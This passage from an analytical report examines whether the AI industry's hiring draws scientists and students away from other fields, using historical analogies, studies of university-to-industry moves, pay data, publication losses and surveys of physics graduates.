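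After the émigrés arrived, American mathematicians whose work overlapped with theirs published less relative to other American mathematicians. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very highly cited paper. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

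In a second paper, *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), they looked at how American mathematicians changed topics. On balance, the Americans moved away from areas where brilliant new colleagues had arrived. Competition with the newcomers seems to have mattered more than the chance to learn their unfamiliar ideas.

This shock is useful because it was close to the opposite of an AI boom, bringing people into a field instead of taking them out. If university posts were scarce enough for arrivals to push Americans out, departures should let others in. When an AI company hires a physicist from a university with fifty good applicants for every permanent post, one of the other forty-nine can take the job, and physics may lose very little. The replacement may be less able than the person who left, though, which a count of staff would miss. A field that already has unfilled posts loses a researcher with each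 departure.

The American mathematicians who changed topic also stayed within mathematics. Moving from differential equations to a neighbouring area is a much smaller change than moving from ecology to machine learning, and the size of the change matters a great deal.

### COVID-19 and the pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research*, a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hill and colleagues used data on more than 25 million papers to measure how far scientists move from their earlier work and what happens when they do.

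The measure uses the journals that a scientist cites. For each new paper, Hill and colleagues count how many references go to each journal, and do the same for the author's other recent papers. If a and b are the two lists of counts, the size of the pivot is one minus their cosine similarity:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A pivot score of 0 means that the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the researcher's past work, and a score of 1 means it cites none of them. Suppose 80% of a chemist's past references went to a chemistry journal and 20% to a physics journal. If her new paper takes 40% of its references from the chemistry journal and 60% from a machine-learning journal, her pivot score is about 0.46.

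Impact falls steeply as this score rises. Hill and colleagues call a paper high-impact if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The penalty appears in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades, which fits Hombert and Matray's account, in which specialised skills don't transfer well.

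Scientists who choose to switch topics may differ from those who don't, since some may be leaving work that was already failing. The pandemic offers a better test of how switching affects citations because it gave thousands of scientists in good standing the same sudden reason to switch. COVID-19 papers attracted a great deal of attention, but Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025) reports that this did not make up for the citations scientists lost by switching.

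Other topics lost output during the COVID-19 research boom. In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2022) sorted 3.6 million biomedical papers by subject heading. Papers under headings related to COVID-19 increased about 6.5-fold, while papers under unrelated headings fell by 10–12%. Publications from clinical trials fell by 24%.

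Not all of that was crowding out. Laboratories closed, hospitals suspended trials and parents looked after children at home, so unrelated research would have shrunk even if nobody had switched to studying the virus. Journals also published COVID-19 papers unusually quickly, which made the shift look larger and faster than it was. AI spending doesn't close laboratories, so 10–12% probably overestimates the effect a similar rush into AI would have on other research.

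Most scientists who switched to pandemic research also had little to gain apart from grants and the chance to help, whereas AI companies can offer large salaries. A chemist who would otherwise refuse to lower their chance of writing an important paper might do so for three times the pay, especially since many companies value working products more than citations.

### The Second World War

During the Second World War, the US government deliberately brought about the largest diversion of scientists in modern history. Its Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to work on radar, rockets, penicillin and much else. Many physicists left their own research to join these projects.

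The war did serious harm to ordinary science, much of it by interrupting training. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, OSRD head Vannevar Bush estimated that the war had kept about 150,000 students from earning science and technology degrees. He expected the shortfall in advanced degrees to reach about 17,000 by 1955. Military service caused most of the shortfall, rather than wartime research, but losing students for any other reason would cause a similar delay.

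Yet the research effort also had lasting benefits. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used records of OSRD-funded inventions to compare places and technologies that received a lot of this money with others that received little. The places with more wartime research patented more in the same technologies, and had more high-tech businesses and jobs, until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to clustering, in which inventors and companies settle near others who do similar work and learn from them.

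American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies that the OSRD had funded. Other fields therefore lost share permanently, but they did not necessarily shrink, because total research grew so much after the war.

Some of the gains reached fields far from weapons. Edward Purcell, a physicist who had worked on radar at MIT, helped discover nuclear magnetic resonance in ordinary matter just after the war. Chemists now use the method to work out the structure of molecules, and hospitals use it in MRI scanners.

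The comparison with AI has limits. The OSRD chose its projects for military reasons, and it was a temporary agency whose scientists mostly expected to go back to their universities. When they did, the government was willing to pay for peacetime research on a scale not seen before 1940. AI companies have no plan for the physicists they hire to go back to universities, and public science budgets are hardly growing.

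### What the cases predict for AI

The first losses should appear among young people in fields whose skills AI companies want, such as physics, mathematics and statistics. A field that trains few programmers should lose much less. Total staff numbers will change slowly, even in the most exposed fields. In France in the 1990s, other sectors' share of recruits fell by about a sixth. If a boom cut a field's intake by that much, and the field normally replaced 3% of its researchers each year, after four years it would be about 2% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If the boom cut intake by half, the field would be 6% smaller.

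However, a small gap can last for decades. *Careers in Finance* (2026) followed 11,255 professionals who worked in finance, manufacturing or high technology at some point between 1980 and 2017. Twenty years into their careers, 75% were still where they had started, either in finance or outside it. Most of the students who choose AI over physics in 2026 will probably never become physicists, whatever happens to AI spending in 2030. Physics could recruit more people later to replace them, but only if it has enough jobs for them.

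The prediction that established scientists will stay put is less certain. In France, a 5% premium in starting pay coincided with a near doubling of ICT's share of recruits, but older workers hardly moved. AI companies offer some researchers several times their university salary, far above any premium in the French data. Such offers could draw away senior people who stayed put through every earlier boom, and their departure would harm a field immediately because senior scientists also run laboratories and train students.

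If AI spending falls, some of the people it employed will look for work elsewhere. How much other sciences gain from them depends partly on what they learned and when they return. Knowledge of how to train one generation of models may lose as much value as French ICT skills did, while a good grounding in statistics or computing should remain useful in almost any laboratory. A physicist who returns after five years in AI has to pivot again, to a subject that has changed, and is likely to be less productive at first than a colleague who never left.

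## Are AI companies taking researchers from universities?

Earlier booms drew in many students but few established scientists. In this boom, university AI researchers are the established scientists most likely to leave, because AI companies want the skills they already have. Their departures don't directly take anyone from biology or physics, but they can still harm other fields, because some AI researchers also work in other parts of computer science and companies publish less of what they find than universities do.

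### Growth on both sides

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. It matched researchers' published papers to US Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings. People who join companies often stop publishing, so they would be hard to track through papers alone. The study counts people as AI researchers if they have published most in AI or a closely related subject, such as machine learning or computer vision.

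The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means almost any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and Google.

The number of AI researchers at universities also rose, from about 3,800 in the first years of the data to 12,000 in the last, even though universities' share fell by 20 percentage points. The number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. Akcigit and colleagues think doctoral students and adjunct teachers make up a growing part of the university total, so the number of professors probably grew more slowly. Universities might have had more AI researchers if companies had hired fewer.

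The number of AI researchers in industry rose from about 7,500 in 2001–10 to about 18,000 in 2011–21, and people born outside the US made up about 60% of the increase. This fits David and Hall's view that immigration supplies most of the extra researchers in the short run. But some of these foreign-born researchers had probably studied or worked at American universities first, and might otherwise have stayed there.

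In the last years of the data, AI researchers also made up about 2% of the 570,000 scientists the study found at universities. Even if all of them had left, the direct loss to university science would have been small.

### The pay gap

Companies have come to pay their best-paid AI researchers far more than universities pay theirs. The table shows the earnings, in 2015 dollars, that put an AI researcher in the top 1% or top 10% of each sector.

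| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Universities, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

At the top 1% threshold, the pay gap in AI grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million, an increase of about 400%, compared with 75% among scientists in all fields. The true gap in AI is probably larger, because the records exclude stock options that employees have not yet exercised.

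Universities did not cause this by cutting salaries. Over the two decades, average university pay for all scientists fell by less than 1% after inflation. It fell by 22% for AI researchers, but Akcigit and colleagues attribute the difference to the growing number of students and adjuncts in the group.

Since 2021, a few offers have gone much higher. In a *Nature* essay republished on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That is more than twenty times the top 1% threshold of 2021, even after adjusting for inflation. The researcher had co-founded an AI start-up, so the offer is weak evidence of what an ordinary professor could get.

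Researchers value the freedom to publish as well as money. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which companies that let researchers publish could hire them for about 20% less than companies that didn't. But for many researchers, higher industry pay outweighs that freedom. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after leaving a university for industry, AI researchers earned 63% more than similar people who had moved between universities.

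### Who leaves

Around 2010, 2.2% of university AI researchers left for industry each year. By 2021, the figure was 3.4%, or roughly 400 of the 12,000 in the data. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

Most of the increase came from researchers under 40, whose yearly rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. The rate among older researchers rose only from 0.8% to 1.1%. Young researchers also went increasingly to large, established companies, which the study defines as those at least 20 years old with 1,000 or more employees. The rate of such moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6%. Part of that rise may have come from Google turning 20 in 2018 and so starting to meet the study's definition.

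Departures from universities rose modestly compared with pay in industry. Average pay for AI researchers in industry rose by about 30% between 2001–10 and 2011–21. The number leaving universities each year rose by 12 per 1,000 researchers, which would add up to an extra 6% of researchers over five years. That suggests a φ of roughly 0.2, where φ is the percentage of researchers who leave when AI pay rises by 1%. This estimate is rough because the periods don't match exactly and better hardware also drew people to companies. In the earlier example, a φ of 0.2 gave a diversion ratio of about 0.22.

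Sanders and Schneier report that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. The figure comes from a model that Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues built from data on nearly seven million papers (*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, 2025).

The comparison is between people who are far apart in both career stage and citations. If being early in a career made a move ten times more likely, and being highly cited made it ten times more likely again, the model would put the combined difference at 100 times. An early-career researcher with average citations would be only ten times more likely to leave than the veteran.

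The ratio also doesn't show how many people leave. If one in 5,000 ordinary veterans moved each year, 100 times that rate would be 2%. The ratio doesn't show a trend either, because it would stay the same if departures from both groups halved. In addition, many researchers five years into their careers hold temporary posts and have to move somewhere. Akcigit and colleagues' job records, which count actual moves, show that researchers under 40 are about six times more likely to leave than older ones.

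### Competing for the same people

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracks about 150,000 computer scientists around the world through conference papers and online professional profiles. Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 5% were working three years later for one of six big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft). Another 26% were on the tenure track, the usual route to a permanent university post in the US. Of those who finished in 2020, 11% were working for one of the six companies three years later, and 15% were on the tenure track.

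AI papers predicted a job at one of the six companies better than they predicted a university job. That could mean companies look for good AI researchers, or only that people who want company jobs choose to work on AI. To distinguish between these explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers.

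Luck plays a large part in which borderline papers get in. When NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, tested its reviewing in 2014, a second set of reviewers rejected about 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Two authors with equally good papers can get different results, and any later difference in their careers may be due to the decision itself.

The study covers nearly 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020 and didn't already work for the six companies. Accepted authors had better scores on average, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors with similar scores, ages and job histories. They then compared how the two groups' careers changed.

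Acceptance raised the chance of working for one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. A simpler, unweighted comparison gives an increase of 2.4 points, compared with a rate of about 4.5% among rejected authors. The effect reached 9.4 points after three years for students and postdoctoral researchers, but was about 2 points for established university staff.

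Universities still attracted some of these researchers. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, accepted women were about 7 percentage points more likely than rejected women to be on the tenure track one to two years later, and they showed no lasting increase in jobs at the six companies. Accepted men went to the companies instead.

Unlike the banks in Shu's study, then, AI companies choose people by the same evidence of research ability that universities use.

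### After the data end

None of these numbers measures the present boom. Akcigit and colleagues' job records stop in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and the ICLR sample includes only researchers who submitted papers by 2020. Company spending on AI has grown enormously since then, so the rate of departures may have risen well above 3.4%, but no comparable data yet show whether it has.

In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Google and Anthropic had hired three well-known economics professors in the preceding months. All four are on leave from their universities, so a count of resignations would miss them, and a count of all departures would include people who may return.

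### The missing papers

Researchers publish much less after they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved from one university to another. Both groups chose to change jobs, so they are more alike than people who moved and people who stayed. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers a year than expected based on the comparison group, and obtaining 530% more patents.

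The second percentage is large because these researchers had few patents to begin with. Before moving, they averaged 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the changes amount to about 1.3 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents per person.

Miserocchi and colleagues similarly compared people who joined the six big companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. Their figures are lower because they count only papers at major computer science conferences. More important for the question of crowding out, they separate AI from the rest of computer science.

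| Area | Papers per person in the year before joining a company | Change five years after joining |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.214 | −0.099 (−46%) |
| Computing infrastructure, such as databases and networks | 0.124 | −0.069 (−56%) |
| Software and physical computing, including robotics | 0.099 | −0.076 (−77%) |
| Security, privacy and society, including computational biology | 0.042 | −0.037 (−87%) |

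From these losses, they estimate that 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science are lost each year. They don't show the calculation, but they seem to have multiplied the yearly loss per person (0.183 papers outside AI) by roughly 10,700 people, since dividing each total by its loss per person gives about that number.

Losing the 1,050 AI papers reduces public knowledge about AI but does not shrink any other field. Losing the 1,978 papers is closer to crowding out, because they would have been about other subjects, such as security, robotics and programming languages. The second loss is larger because the researchers the companies hired had been publishing more outside AI than in it.

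1,978 papers is probably too high as an estimate of what other computer science loses to AI hiring. When a university loses a candidate to Google, it usually offers the job to someone else, and the calculation leaves out the papers that person writes. It also seems to count a paper as lost whenever one author drops out, even if the others still publish it, and ICLR papers have about five authors on average.

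The six companies also hire for many purposes besides AI. Amazon needs database researchers for its cloud business, and IBM was recruiting computer scientists long before the boom. The comparison requires five years of data after each move, and the data end in 2023, so it excludes anyone who moved after 2018.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. Miserocchi and colleagues could follow only about 150,000 of the nearly 900,000 authors in their publication data, and they left out companies such as OpenAI. They also note that the measured fall in publishing after a move could be too large if some researchers published unusually heavily beforehand to attract an offer, or too small if others were on course to publish even more.

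The errors are so large in both directions that the total is little more than a guess. The fall per person is much better established, and it is steeper outside AI than within it, so hiring by big technology companies probably reduces public research outside AI, at least within computer science.

### Fewer papers or less research?

Sanders and Schneier fear that the outflow of researchers will weaken curiosity-driven research and leave fewer people free to criticise the companies. They also think the companies are wrong to pay so much for individual stars, because larger teams tend to produce more influential papers. They advise universities to stay out of the bidding, raise pay for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and limit pay growth for the most prominent professors. That would at least direct the money towards the young researchers most likely to leave, although few universities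 could match a 63% rise.

A researcher who publishes less after joining a company may be doing just as much research. Companies keep many results to themselves, turn some into products and patent others. They have also published some of the field's most important work, including the transformer.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. Miserocchi and colleagues found that when people joined the six companies, their chance of writing an AI paper among the most cited 10% rose from about 0.8% to 1.2% a year. Their chance of writing a paper outside AI that ranked in the most cited 10% fell from about 1.5% to 1.1%.

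By contrast, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. Both results can be true if company researchers write a few very successful papers and many more that few people notice. Timing may also matter. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, an earlier study by Jurowetzki's team found that citations rise temporarily after a move.

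When researchers move from universities to AI companies, AI research may lose less than other sciences do. A company that hires a machine-learning researcher can use her unpublished results, so AI research as a whole may lose nothing, but a chemist who would have used those results can't. Patents make inventions public but let their owners stop others from using them.

Employers may also block work researchers want to publish. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so it is hard to know how common this is.

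Miserocchi and colleagues warn that if robotics and security researchers move to companies, fewer independent experts will be left to test whether surgical robots are safe or whether AI systems protect personal data. They also cite work by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that students start fewer companies after technology firms hire away their AI professors.

### Are companies hoarding researchers?

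If a company hires researchers and gives them nothing useful to do, their research is lost. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in the working paper *Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation* that large companies sometimes do this on purpose. Top AI researchers are scarce, so a dominant company can protect its profits by employing people whom a challenger would otherwise hire. One possible sign is garden leave, in which a company pays departing employees to stay at home for months before they can join a competitor. Wu and Qian propose limits on the practice.

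This is harsher than ordinary defensive hiring, where a company may still use the researchers it overpays. In *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone?*, Akcigit and Goldschlag model a case closer to Wu and Qian's, in which an established company hires an inventor at a high salary but doesn't use the invention because a new product would compete with its existing ones.

The International Center for Law & Economics' article *Gotta Catch ’Em All?*, which criticizes antitrust campaigns against big technology companies, argues that Wu and Qian claim far more than their data show. They found that one group of software companies kept more of their skilled employees after the US Supreme Court weakened the companies' patent protection. Their claims about idle researchers, blocked rivals and lost discoveries come from their model's assumptions.

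That criticism seems right, because there is a simpler explanation. A company that can't rely on patents depends more on what its employees know, so it has good reason to keep them even if it makes full use of their skills. To show hoarding, Wu and Qian would need evidence that the people who stayed produced less than they would have elsewhere.

Evidence on where researchers go is also inconclusive. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the leading companies are taking a rising share of AI hires. They might be trying to deprive their rivals of talent, but they might also attract researchers because they have the best hardware and the most interesting projects. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers keep moving between the leading AI companies despite enormous pay, so any efforts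 to keep them from rivals are not working very well.

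## Are scientists and students in other fields moving into AI?

Some scientists and students in other fields are moving into AI, but there is much less evidence about them than about AI researchers who leave universities. The largest dataset covers only computer science, and the most useful survey covers only people with new physics degrees. Both show people moving into AI from neighbouring subjects, but the losses look small relative to the size of those subjects, and some of these people would probably have left anyway.

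### Moves within computer science

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed 3.7 million authors of computer science papers between 1990 and 2025. They sorted the papers into AI, theory, and systems (including networks, databases, security and software engineering). For each year, they assigned every author to the subfield in which that author published most, and they counted a move when it differed from the author's subfield in their previous active year.

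Of the 918,862 moves, about 494,000 (53.81%) were into AI. The other 424,000 were into systems or theory, but some of those were between these two fields, so at most 424,000 were out of AI. Moves into AI therefore outnumbered moves out of it by at least 70,000.

AI's true net gain could be several times larger than the minimum of 70,000. If 200,000 of the moves were between systems and theory, only 224,000 would have been out of AI, and its net gain would be 270,000. That is an average of about 7,500 a year over 36 years, compared with about 2,000 a year for the minimum. At least three-quarters of the authors never moved, since 918,862 moves can involve at most that many people.

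Two facts suggest a real drift into AI: more than half of all moves ended there, and AI had a net gain in every year of the data. The first is less dramatic than it sounds, because half of all moves would end in AI even if it lost as many people as it gained and nobody moved between systems and theory.

In this study, a researcher can count as moving into or out of AI without changing careers. Suppose a database researcher's only paper in 2021 is about detecting spam, which counts as AI, and her only paper in 2022 is about data storage. The study would count her as moving into AI and then out again, even if she never changed jobs. Round trips like hers add equally to arrivals and departures, so they cancel out in the net gain. The net gain is therefore more reliable than the 53.81%.

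The AI category also includes computational drug discovery, AI in cancer detection and machine learning in healthcare. A network engineer who starts using AI to detect tumours in scans therefore counts as a gain for AI, although medicine may have gained more from the move.

AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, so the combined share of systems and theory fell from 60% to under 45%. If the total number of papers grew by somewhat more than a third, systems and theory published as many papers in 2025 as in 2017. Lu and colleagues report that computer science as a whole expanded, but they give only shares for the subfields. Their yearly inflow rates also combine people who switched with people publishing for the first time, so they don't show how much of AI's growth came from systems and theory.

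### Who makes these moves?

Lu and colleagues report that the likelihood of moving into AI peaks at "age 31.8" and that the typical mover is in mid-career. But they define age in their supplement as the number of years since an author's first paper. Someone who first published at 25 would therefore reach the peak at about 57, which is late for mid-career. A peak that late also contradicts their statement that late-career researchers do not retool.

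The explanation probably lies in what their statistical model holds constant. Let a be the years since an author's first paper and h the number of active years the author has spent in the current subfield. The model predicts the logarithm of the odds of a move into AI:

log-odds = 0.073a − 0.00115a² − 0.193h + other terms

(The paper rounds the second coefficient to 0.001, but a peak at 31.8 implies about 0.00115.) The peak comes from comparing people with the same h. A researcher who has been publishing for 32 years but has spent only two of them in her current subfield has probably changed subject several times, so another change wouldn't be surprising.

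Most people don't have careers like that. For someone who publishes in the same subfield every year, a and h rise together, and the model implies that the odds of moving into AI fall by at least 11% with each extra year. This agrees with the evidence from earlier booms and from university AI departments, where young people were the most likely to move.

Researchers who move tend to have slightly stronger records than those who stay. When Lu and colleagues rank authors by how much they had published before, the likelihood of moving peaks at the 82nd percentile. They report a similar peak for citations, but their coefficients put it beyond the 100th percentile, so the likelihood rises all the way to the most cited authors. The odds of moving are about 14% higher for the most cited authors than for those in the middle. Other subfields may therefore lose slightly better researchers than a simple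 count would suggest, although the model explains only a small part of who moves.

Lu and colleagues also counted new ideas to see how the subfields changed. They treated a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers two years in a row. Outside AI, the share of ideas that were new has fallen below its pre-2012 level. AI's popularity may be responsible, but the share would tend to fall in any maturing subject because each noun can be new only once.

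None of this evidence covers chemists or biologists. Their work is further from AI than a database researcher's, so they face a larger pivot penalty and probably move into AI less often.

### From research jobs to AI jobs

Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, found in *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) that across the whole labour market, about 38.5% of people who switch jobs now also change occupation, up from 35% in 2019. Those who become AI engineers or AI project coordinators most often come from academia and research or from data analysis, followed closely by manufacturing engineering.

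Over the same period, employers advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the jobs these people were leaving.

| Occupation | Change in job postings, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI engineers and AI project coordinators | +33% |
| Data centre technicians | +28% |
| Academic researchers | −8% |
| Data analysts | −15% |
| Research scientists | −25% |

These figures could mean that AI companies are hiring researchers away from jobs they could have kept, or that a weak research job market is forcing researchers out and AI is the obvious place to go.

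Whether AI crowds out other fields depends a great deal on why scientists leave them. If a chemist leaves a drug company that wanted to keep her because an AI company pays twice as much, the AI boom has drawn her out of chemistry. But if the drug company runs short of money and closes her laboratory, and she finds a job in AI three months later, she would have left chemistry even without the boom and might have gone into insurance.

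Falling job postings are some evidence that weak demand is pushing scientists out of their fields. If AI companies were hiring away scientists their laboratories still wanted, the laboratories would advertise for replacements, and postings should rise, at least at first. The 25% fall suggests that employers wanted fewer research scientists. Higher interest rates and cuts to public research funding could both reduce demand.

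The pull of AI jobs can also reduce job postings in other fields, because a laboratory with a fixed salary budget may cancel a planned opening when competition from AI raises pay. Pay data would help distinguish this explanation from the other, but Revelio Labs doesn't report pay, so either or both could be true.

Researchers can be the most common source of AI workers even if only a small share of them leave for AI. Suppose 5,000 of a country's 500,000 researchers move into AI jobs, along with 4,000 of its 5 million engineers. Researchers would be the biggest source, even though 99% of them stayed.

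The occupations don't correspond to scientific fields, either. A "research scientist" may study polymers or, at Google, build language models. An AI project coordinator manages the development and introduction of AI systems and may do no research. So these figures show that research experience is a common route into AI work, but not which sciences are losing people.

### New physicists

Some direct counts are available for physics. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) surveys new graduates of American physics departments every year, and it first asked about AI with the class of 2023–24. The table gives the results for graduates who took jobs, as reported in APS News' *AIP report* (2025).

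| | Bachelor's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Work in AI development | 1 in 12 | Almost 1 in 5 |
| Routinely use AI at work | Nearly 1 in 4 | 2 in 5 |

The "almost 1 in 5" figure for new physics doctorates comes from a small sample. AIP based its findings on 263 people with doctorates and 439 with bachelor's degrees, so the figure represents about 50 doctorate holders at most. With random variation alone, the true proportion could be from about 14% to 24%.

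The fifth counted under "AI development" also includes people who build AI for physics. One respondent, a postdoctoral researcher, develops "large AI models to estimate distances to galaxies" and is still an astronomer. Another develops camera-based detection for self-driving cars and has probably left physics.

The question was new, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. But physicists were leaving for other technical jobs long before ChatGPT. According to Physics Today's *Business, STEM jobs offer strong starting salaries to new physics PhDs* (2025), nearly three-quarters of those who earned doctorates between 2018 and 2022 worked in computer software, data science, engineering or physics. Many of the physicists who now develop AI would probably have left physics in 2019 too, to become data scientists or programmers.

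Starting pay gave these graduates little reason to choose one of those fields over another. For potentially permanent jobs, the median was at least $115,000 in all four, including physics, and highest in business, at $132,000. These figures mostly predate the boom and exclude temporary postdoctoral posts, which pay much less. Even before AI companies started raising their offers, a physicist who wanted a university career had to accept several years of low pay.

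To see what the survey might mean for physics as a whole, suppose that 50 of every 100 new PhDs would have stayed in physics research without the boom, and that 5 of those 50 are among the 19 or so who now work in AI development. The rest of the 19 either still do physics or would have left for another industry anyway. Physics research would then lose a tenth of its recruits. If it replaces 3% of its researchers each year, after four years it would be about 1.2% smaller than without the boom. If it lost 15 recruits instead of 5, it would be about 3.6% smaller. Nobody has measured how many recruits physics has lost, and these estimates assume that laboratories can't fill the places with other applicants.

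AI development has almost certainly drawn very few physics bachelor's graduates away from physics, and has probably drawn more away from programming. Physics Today's *Physics bachelor’s holders find jobs in many sectors* reports that 27% of first jobs for the classes of 2021 and 2022 were in engineering, 16% in computer software and only 11% in physics or astronomy. If the 1 in 12 graduates who went into AI development came evenly from all the jobs they used to take, fewer than 1 in 100 chose it over physics or astronomy.

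Physics is also a poor guide to sciences whose skills AI companies want less. A good test would compare the first jobs of people with new doctorates in physics, mathematics and biology over the same years. This is possible with the US Survey of Earned Doctorates, a yearly census of people receiving research doctorates.

### Are students giving up on physics?

The number of physics bachelor's degrees awarded in the US fell for the third year in a row in 2022–23. Departments awarded 8,295, 11% below the record of 9,296 in 2020, according to *The week in physics* (2024), a blog's repost of a Physics Today item.

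The present AI boom can't have caused this decline, which started before it. Most people who graduated in the summer of 2023 had chosen their subject by 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and degrees in the physical sciences as a whole fell by about 10% between 2018 and 2022. Interest in machine learning was already growing during those years, so it may have had some influence.

The pattern across departments also suggests a cause other than AI. Departments that offer no doctorate awarded over 20% fewer degrees, while those with doctoral programmes awarded only about 4% fewer. If students who might have become researchers were leaving for AI, the larger, doctoral departments should have seen a bigger drop. The smaller departments may have had trouble recruiting students of any kind.

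Most students who started college in autumn 2023, the first autumn after ChatGPT's release, will graduate in 2027. Any effect on their choices should therefore appear in applications and enrolments well before degrees.

Young people were the first to move into technology during the dot-com boom, which gives reason to expect some movement into AI now. But French ICT companies hired many beginners in the 1990s, and today's technology companies seem less willing to. New graduates made up only 7% of hires at large technology companies in 2024, less than half their share in 2019, according to the investment firm SignalFire, as cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site. The figure covers all jobs, so AI teams may have hired a larger share of beginners. Still, a student who gives up chemistry for AI may find that the jobs go to people with experience.

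Students might switch anyway, because they choose a subject based on the pay they expect, and Romer found that they knew little about actual pay. A few enormous offers could mislead many of them. In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (2026), Sanders and Schneier suggest that technical experts with more modest salaries may reconsider their careers when they see such payouts. A student who hears about $250 million for one researcher learns almost nothing about what an ordinary AI engineer earns. If enough students overestimated ordinary AI pay and switched, other sciences would lose people whom AI companies then didn't hire.

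### Professors from other subjects

The best-known moves involve senior academics. *The Atlantic* roughly counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. OpenAI has recruited people who studied black holes, string theory and pure mathematics, and Anthropic has hired physicists, economists and philosophers.

Eighty professors are about one in 7,000 of the 570,000 scientists whom Akcigit and colleagues found at American universities. The 80 include computer scientists, who may be the majority, and people who left their universities before the boom. Even if each of the 80 produced as much research as twenty ordinary scientists, their departure would reduce university research by less than 0.3%.

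Losing researchers to AI could seriously harm a small field. If only fifteen people in the world work on a problem in string theory, research on it may nearly stop when two of them leave for OpenAI. Students can suffer too, and some told *The Atlantic* that their courses had been cancelled because the professor was on leave at an AI company.

The work these professors do in their new jobs also varies. Jacob Tsimerman, the prize-winning mathematician who announced his move in July, joined OpenAI's safety division, so he will probably do much less mathematics. Tiku reports that the three economists whom Google and Anthropic hired already specialised in AI's effect on jobs and will continue to study it. They will have less independence and teach less, but economics won't necessarily lose their research.

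Many professors who have joined AI companies are officially on leave. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who have taken such leave to stay at the companies, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. He finds it hard to imagine giving up a company's computing power to return to graduate students with very little equipment. This reason to stay seems weaker for philosophers and pure mathematicians, who need less equipment, although AI tools may be changing that for mathematicians.

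News reports can't show how common these moves are, because they cover prize-winners who join OpenAI but usually not those who turn it down, or average physicists who leave. The cases do show that some leading scientists outside AI will now leave secure jobs to work on it, despite good reasons to stay.

### The AlphaFold team

In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, its AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, is leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).

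A Chinese summary of that article, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), reports that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the past year. Some went to projects built around Gemini, Google's large language model, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold. Nearly a quarter of the authors who had worked full-time at DeepMind have left the company. Two of them, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined Anthropic with Jumper.

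The team's break-up is only partly a loss to biology, because the members now working on enzyme design, genomics or drug discovery are still doing biological research. The people who moved to general Gemini projects are a clearer loss, although some of those projects are meant to help scientists.

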